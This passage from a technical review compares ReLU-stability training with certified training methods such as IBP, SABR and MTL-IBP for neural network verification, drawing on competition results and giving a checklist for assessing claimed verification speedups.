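These figures are also maxima, taken from the best of roughly 140 combinations of 18 stabilizers with eight workable pairs of verifier and network (MN-BaB could not handle C3). Averaging over five seeds makes it less likely that a single lucky run explains a result. But Xu and colleagues found that the best way of estimating bounds varied with the verifier and the problem, so a developer who has to pick one combination in advance should expect less than the maximum. However, they used one fixed group of settings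 per network, and they note that tuning might have produced larger gains.

The study's speedups leave out every run that failed or timed out, which can make an improved network look slower to verify. Suppose a verifier solves ten of 50 problems on the baseline network in 10 seconds each and times out on the rest. After stability training, it solves those ten in 2 seconds each and another 30 in 100 seconds each. The mean time per solved problem rises from 10 to 75.5 seconds, so the network appears over seven times slower to verify, even though the verifier solves more problems and solves the original ten faster. If each timeout counts as 300 seconds, the mean falls from 242 to about 120 seconds. On M2, MN-BaB solved all 50 problems with and without the RS loss, so its 14-fold speedup there largely avoids this problem and is the most trustworthy in the study.

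### The small gain on the convolutional network

The modest speedup on C3 is consistent with the small change in its stability. Without losing accuracy, Xu and colleagues raised the share of stable neurons by as much as 55 percentage points on M6, but by only about one point on C3, where most neurons were already stable.

The small radii probably contributed to this, because fewer neurons cross zero in a smaller region. On C3 the radii ran from 0.0018 to 0.0026, a quarter to a third of the smaller CIFAR-10 radius that Xiao and colleagues used (2/255, or about 0.0078).

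A one-point rise in the share of stable neurons can matter, because the number of unstable neurons that remain is more important than the percentage that are stable. In the MNIST control of Xiao and colleagues at ε = 0.1, 94.2% of the 4,804 neurons were stable. The RS loss raised this to 97.9%, which cut the number of unstable neurons from about 279 to about 101, and solving became 13 times faster. The result for C3 therefore suggests that stability training has less to offer when a network is already stable at the radius in question. It does not suggest that the method fails on convolutional networks in general, since all the networks of Xiao and colleagues were convolutional.

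The 14-fold speedup is not a replication of the 13-fold one, because the baselines differed. Xiao and colleagues started from a network that already had an L1 penalty and pruning, while Xu and colleagues started from one with no stabilizer and describe no L1 penalty. When Xu and colleagues say "without loss of accuracy", they mean accuracy on clean test images only. No brackets like those above are available for their networks, so a loss of robustness would have gone unnoticed.

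### Changes in verifiers since the two studies

When Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments, the fastest exact verifier they knew of used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) and ran on CPUs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition computed bounds on GPUs and combined these bounds with branch and bound.

Of the three verifiers that Xu and colleagues used, only α,β-CROWN is still among the leaders. In the 2025 competition, nnenum came sixth of seven, and in 2026, 11th of 13. MN-BaB entered neither. The runner-up in 2026 was a new tool called Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

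The leading verifier now includes Clip-and-Verify. On problems about the stability of control systems, this addition cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half, according to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition. It requires no retraining and doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, so a stability penalty now has to be weighed against it.

The speedup also depends on hardware. Xu and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on one processor core, but its developers designed it for GPUs and entered it in the competition using a machine with a 24 GB GPU. A GPU can process many subproblems at once. If stability training reduces a search from 500 subproblems to 50, a single core may finish ten times sooner, but a GPU that can handle all 500 in one batch may save very little time. The saving should carry over better to GPUs in searches with millions of subproblems. Neither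 study tested these predictions.

Stability training could still save verifiers a lot of work. SuperSimple, a 2026 entry, runs an attack and then computes bounds once, without splitting any neurons. In the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the difference comes from benchmarks that SuperSimple could not handle and from its weaker hardware, but the rest suggests that many proofs still need a search. Even α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks on networks with certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check.

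The competition compares verifiers on fixed networks, so we cannot use its results to determine how much faster α,β-CROWN would be on a network trained with the RS loss than on a matching control. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the experiment of Xiao and colleagues with a current verifier on a GPU.

### A checklist for claimed speedups

The points below apply to any claim that a training method makes verification some number of times faster.

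1. Find out whether the control had the same L1 penalty, pruning and adversarial training as the new network. Against adversarial training alone, the RS network of Xiao and colleagues would appear thousands of times faster to solve.

2. Check which parts of the running time count. A speedup of 13 in solving became 2.9 once building was included. Starting the program takes time as well, between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds for the tools in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. If the actual work falls from 1 second to 0.1, a clock that includes this start-up shows an improvement from 6.6 to 5.7 seconds. Someone who verifies thousands of images in one run pays the start-up cost only once, so the right clock depends on the use.

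3. Look for the time limit, the number of timeouts and the value given to each. Without these, the mean is hard to interpret. If the limits differ between the networks, as in the first row of the MNIST sequence, the ratio of the means is meaningless.

4. Separate proofs from counterexamples. A verifier often needs little time to refute a property, so a less robust network can look faster. Liu and colleagues describe such a case, in which an adversarially trained network had a short average time because the verifier quickly refuted many of its properties.

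5. Compare clean accuracy, and then work out the bracket on true robust accuracy for both networks. If the brackets overlap, a higher provable accuracy does not show that the new network is more robust. A strong attack on the undecided images may narrow the bracket at little cost.

6. Check the radius and the choice of test problems. If an attack or a single round of bounds settles most of them, the experiment says little about searches. If the researchers selected hard problems, the average speedup on the developer's own problems may be smaller. The radius should be the one that the application requires.

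7. Ask whether a better verifier would make the training unnecessary. The baseline should run on the strongest verifier available, on the hardware it was designed for. MN-BaB solved every problem on two baseline networks where other verifiers had room to improve.

8. Distinguish the best result from the typical one. A claim of "up to" some factor should come with the number of combinations tried, the number of training runs and the spread between them. With a single run per setting, small differences mean little.

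9. Confirm that the answers are correct, since a wrong answer can be very fast. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the organizers recorded one result from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT. For proofs, which are harder to check than counterexamples, a second verifier can at least reveal disagreements, and Xu and colleagues cross-checked their results in this way.

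10. Add the extra training time. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the RS loss saved 10.6 seconds of build and solve time per image. If computing the bounds made training ten hours longer, the developer would have to verify about 3,400 images before the penalty saved any time overall.

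## When certified training is the better choice

A developer who wants a provably robust network can also use certified training, which minimizes an upper bound, or an estimate of one, on the worst-case loss over the input region. For image classifiers, it now gives much higher provable accuracy than Xiao and colleagues reached with the RS loss. But it requires a property to train for, and some uses of a network don't have one.

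### Interval bound propagation

The simplest form is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries interval arithmetic through to the class scores. For an image with label y, let mⱼ be the lower bound that the intervals give on the score of class y minus the score of class j. The loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ))

summed over the wrong classes. This is the usual cross-entropy loss with every margin set to its worst possible value, so the loss at an image in the region can never exceed it. If every mⱼ is positive, the intervals already prove the image robust. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the original version needed hundreds of epochs in which the radius grew slowly from zero, while the weight moved from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

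Minimizing the interval loss tends to make neurons stable, even though the loss has no term for stability. An unstable neuron outputs a value between 0 and u. Lowering u narrows that range, which in interval arithmetic can raise the margin bounds but never lower them. A small change in l has no effect, because the ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. The interval loss therefore affects an unstable neuron only through u, and can only push u down. Once u reaches zero, the neuron is stable-inactive.

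This one-sided push is consistent with the bias towards inactive neurons that Shi and colleagues found. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) similarly reports that networks with certified training have sparser activations, meaning more neurons output zero. The RS loss does not favour the inactive state over the active one for any single neuron.

### What each loss penalizes

A toy network from Mao and colleagues shows how the aims differ. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

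2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The interval loss penalizes an unstable neuron only to the extent that it weakens the final bound. The single neuron has bounds of −2 and 2, so it is unstable, and its RS penalty is 0.995 out of a possible 1. Interval arithmetic still puts the output between 0 and 2, which proves without any split that it is never negative. If the output is the margin over a single rival class, raising the constant from 2 to 7 would raise the lower bound to 5 and reduce the interval loss from 0.69 to 0.007, but the RS penalty would stay at 0.995.

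Conversely, IBP can restrict a network in ways that exact verification doesn't require. In the earlier example with two always-active neurons whose x terms cancel, an exact verifier finds that the sum is 4 without splitting, while naive intervals give 3 to 5. The RS loss is already near its minimum for both neurons, but if the sum feeds a margin, the interval loss still pushes the weights towards a narrower range. This unnecessary restriction is one reason to expect IBP to lower clean accuracy.

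The interval loss also rewards correct and robust predictions directly, so IBP can do without the adversarial training that the RS loss needs.

### The comparison in 2019

Xiao and colleagues compared their networks with the best published results from certified training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then provable accuracy:

| Setting | RS loss | Wong and co-authors | Mirman and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
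| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.68% / 94.33% | 98.92% / 96.33% | 99.00% / 96.60% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.33% / 80.68% | 85.13% / 56.90% | 96.60% / 82.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 61.12% / 45.93% | 68.28% / 53.89% | 62.00% / 52.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.45% / 20.27% | 28.67% / 21.78% | 54.20% / 35.20% |

The RS loss compared best with certified training on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where its provable accuracy was nearly 24 points higher than that of the method of Wong and co-authors. Mirman and co-authors were 1.3 points ahead of the RS loss, but they tested only 500 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. On CIFAR-10, certified training had higher provable accuracy in every comparison. Mirman and co-authors used slightly smaller radii there (1.785/255 and 7.65/255), but the difference is too small to explain their 15-point lead at the larger radius.

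The comparison also mixes training with verification. Only the RS networks had an exact verifier, which should have favoured them.

### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Surprisingly, loose intervals have mostly worked better than tighter bounds in certified training. Mao and colleagues cite studies that attribute this to tighter relaxations making the loss less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Recent methods therefore keep the intervals but reduce how strongly they constrain the network.

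SABR first runs an attack to find an input x* with high loss. It then computes intervals over a small box around x*, with a radius of perhaps a tenth of ε, and trains on the resulting loss. The interval widths in the first layer shrink in proportion to the box. TAPS splits the network in two. It computes intervals for the first part, then searches within them for a point that gives a high loss when passed through the second. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the search underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

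MTL-IBP is the simplest to add to existing code. It trains on

(1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image) + α · (interval loss)

All four methods train on an estimate that may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The final results are still sound because a verifier checks the trained network.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the attack term with distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one. The method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher adversarially. It then trains the new network to match, on an attacked image, the class probabilities the teacher gives on the clean image, while the interval loss keeps the new network's bounds tight.

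IBP-R, which De Palma and co-authors proposed in 2022 for networks that a branch-and-bound verifier will check, is closer to the RS loss and shows that certified training and stability training overlap. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, it adds a penalty on the area of the network's relaxations to adversarial training. For a single unstable neuron, the triangle relaxation has an area of −ul/2, which uses the same product of bounds as the RS loss but without the tanh that flattens that loss for wide intervals.

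### Current results on CIFAR-10

CTBench, by Mao and colleagues, applies every training method to the same seven-layer convolutional network, tunes each method, and verifies the trained networks with MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Papers in this field call provable accuracy "certified accuracy".

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Provable, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Provable, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
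| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | about 0% | 78.71% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

CROWN-IBP is IBP with tighter linear bounds on the output. The "about 0%" for adversarial training means that the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust. This is weak evidence that the true figure is near zero, because a verifier that could prove a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. Ordinary training of the same network reaches 91.27% clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is about 12 points lower at the smaller radius and 37 points lower at the larger.

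At 2/255, the newer methods improve on IBP by 5 to 8 points of provable accuracy and 7 to 11 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, they are all within a third of a point of IBP in provable accuracy, and only clean accuracy improves.

Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by a single network each, because every method can trade clean accuracy for provable accuracy. They ran 300 training trials per method and setting, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached. At radius 2/255, SABR reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% provable accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 79.87% and 64.54%. CROWN-IBP improved most, reaching 76.33% clean accuracy, nearly nine points higher than in CTBench, with 60.94% provable accuracy. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% provable accuracy, and every method they studied produced some of the best trade-offs. They conclude that progress at large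 radii has stalled.

AD-CERT has the highest provable accuracy reported for ReLU networks in these three studies, at 65.08% for 2/255 and 35.84% for 8/255, with clean accuracies of 79.21% and 53.69%. Its average lead over the best earlier ReLU method is 0.37 points across CIFAR-10 and the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points across runs that differed only in their random seed, so this lead may disappear with retraining. SortNet reaches a higher 40.39% at 8/255, but it uses a special architecture without ReLUs.

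All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, the trade-offs on the test set were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost throughout at 8/255.

CTBench is a better guide than *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026), which reports the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.006, *Veriphi* reports that 67% of images were verified for adversarial training and 1% for IBP. But its networks are small and have an unusual recursive design, and the two methods used different training radii. Its MNIST figures are also doubtful, because the verified share for IBP rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, even though any image that is robust at 0.08 is also robust at 0.01.

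### RS networks against current certified training

None of these three comparisons includes a network trained with the RS loss, but older results allow a rough comparison. Counterexamples already found for the RS networks of Xiao and colleagues limit their provable accuracy to at most 47.79% at 2/255 and 22.74% at 8/255, however fast the verifier. In CTBench, networks trained with plain IBP reach a provable accuracy of 55.99% and 35.28%, with higher clean accuracy at both radii. The RS loss has also lost its advantage on MNIST at 0.3, where the RS network's provable accuracy can be at most 81.70%, compared with 93.80% for IBP.

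This rules out the verifier as an explanation for the gap, but not the network. CTBench uses a deeper architecture with batch normalization and tunes every method. Of Liu and colleagues' RS networks, the one with clean accuracy closest to IBP's (69.3% against 67.49%) reached 44.5% provable accuracy at 2/255. Training the CTBench network with the RS loss and tuning it as thoroughly might close part of the gap.

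### How stable networks with certified training are

Few studies report the number of unstable neurons after certified training. Two of the MNIST networks described earlier allow a fairly close comparison at ε = 0.1, because they have the same number of ReLUs and were checked with the same MILP verifier. The network that Tjeng and colleagues trained with a certified method had about 121 unstable neurons per image, compared with about 101 for the RS network of Xiao and colleagues. Certified training therefore came close to the stability of the RS loss without explicitly optimizing for it, and the verifier found slightly fewer non-robust images for the certified-trained network.

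The newer mixed methods leave more work to the verifier. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP with its published settings for 2/255, linear bounds without splitting certified 50.09% of images, compared with the 63.24% originally reported using branch and bound. About 13 points of provable accuracy thus depend on the search. At 8/255, the figures are 32.33% and 35.44%. For plain IBP at 2/255, linear bounds certified 53.21%, and an attack showed that any verifier could add at most about four points.

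A stability penalty might therefore help most when combined with these methods at small radii. In pruning experiments by Li and colleagues, NRSLoss helped certified training slightly and the plain RS loss did not. Those experiments used a base method older than SABR and MTL-IBP, so they are worth repeating with the newer methods.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, measured stability across many related regions. Proof sharing slightly widens the neuron ranges from one successful proof and saves them as a template. If a later problem's ranges fit inside the template, the verifier can stop early. A template has to cover every neuron that is unstable in any problem it is used for, so it becomes too loose to be useful if different problems make different neurons unstable.

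Das and colleagues trained networks with seven layers of 200 neurons in six ways: ordinary training, PGD, SABR, TAPS, CURE (for several kinds of perturbation at once) and CPD (for patches of altered pixels). For each of 100 images, they generated 1,000 verification problems that let an attacker change between 1 and 30 pixels freely. They then counted jointly stable neurons, which are stable in at least a given share of the problems. If 150 of a layer's 200 neurons are stable in at least 900 of 1,000 problems, joint stability at the 90% level is 75%.

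Joint stability mostly fell quickly in the first layer as the required share of problems rose, but fell much less in later layers. Networks with certified training generally reused templates more often, though the amount varied. At the second layer on MNIST, about 80% of problems fitted the template for TAPS and under 60% for CPD. But certified training did not always bring more joint stability. On CIFAR-10, the early layers of the ordinary and PGD networks had high joint stability and still reused few proofs, because the ranges varied too much between problems. The study includes no RS network and plots shares of stable neurons across problems, so its results can't be used to rank the RS loss against certified training.

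The CORA benchmark in VNN-COMP contains the same architecture trained in three ways, so it is well suited to comparing training methods. The comparison would require splitting the published results by network and by type of answer, because the rules in Ladner and colleagues' report reward counterexamples as much as proofs. A high overall score could therefore come from finding attacks on a weak network.

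### Choosing by case

Certified training should come first for a new image classifier that must be provably robust at a known radius. At small radii, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR suits developers who prioritize clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP suits those who want the most proofs. At 8/255, plain IBP gives nearly the same provable accuracy with fewer settings to tune. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP worked better when some weight stayed on the ordinary loss, and that training at a larger radius than required raised provable accuracy. The RS loss adds little at 8/255 because most of the proofs need no search.

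A developer with a working adversarial training recipe can keep it and add the RS loss, which was one of the method's main attractions in 2018. MTL-IBP is now nearly as convenient because it also adds one term to adversarial training, and both its term and the RS loss use bounds from naive intervals. A developer who has implemented one can therefore test the other with little extra code, ideally on the same network and verifier. AD-CERT can use an existing adversarially trained network as the teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this lowered clean accuracy from 88.67% to 79.21% and raised provable accuracy from about zero to 65.08%. A developer who cannot accept that loss of clean accuracy may do better with a light stability penalty, or with a smaller radius at which the verifier can already handle the network.

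The kind of perturbation matters as much as its size. Das and colleagues left SABR and TAPS out of their final experiments because the verifier proved far fewer properties for these networks when an attacker could change a few pixels completely. The networks had been trained for small changes to every pixel. On the same task, the verifier proved 85% to 98% of problems for the patch-trained CPD networks. The RS loss also depends on the input region, so a mismatch would probably hurt it too, but none of these studies tested this.

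For properties other than robustness, the choice depends on whether training can bound the property directly. If the property requires certain outputs to stay within limits over a box of inputs, interval bounds on those outputs give a certified loss, just as they do for class margins. But networks embedded in a larger optimization problem, like the surrogate models that Tsay trains, may have no fixed output property to certify. The aim there is a MILP that solves quickly, and penalizing unstable neurons helps directly with that. The RS loss also suits a network that must satisfy several properties on the same region, or properties the developer doesn't yet know, since computing it requires only the region and not the required output.

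The choice is least settled for networks used in control. The property often concerns a whole trajectory, such as a car keeping a safe distance, so a bound on one network output is not enough to prove it. Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition describes a tool, also called CORA, that can verify such systems and can train robust networks with zonotopes, shapes that represent how neurons depend on shared inputs. Many controllers have only a few inputs, so a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons, and many neurons become stable on the smaller pieces without special training. None of the studies discussed here compares the RS loss with certified training on a controller, so a developer should begin with input splitting on the existing network and change the training only if that is too slow.
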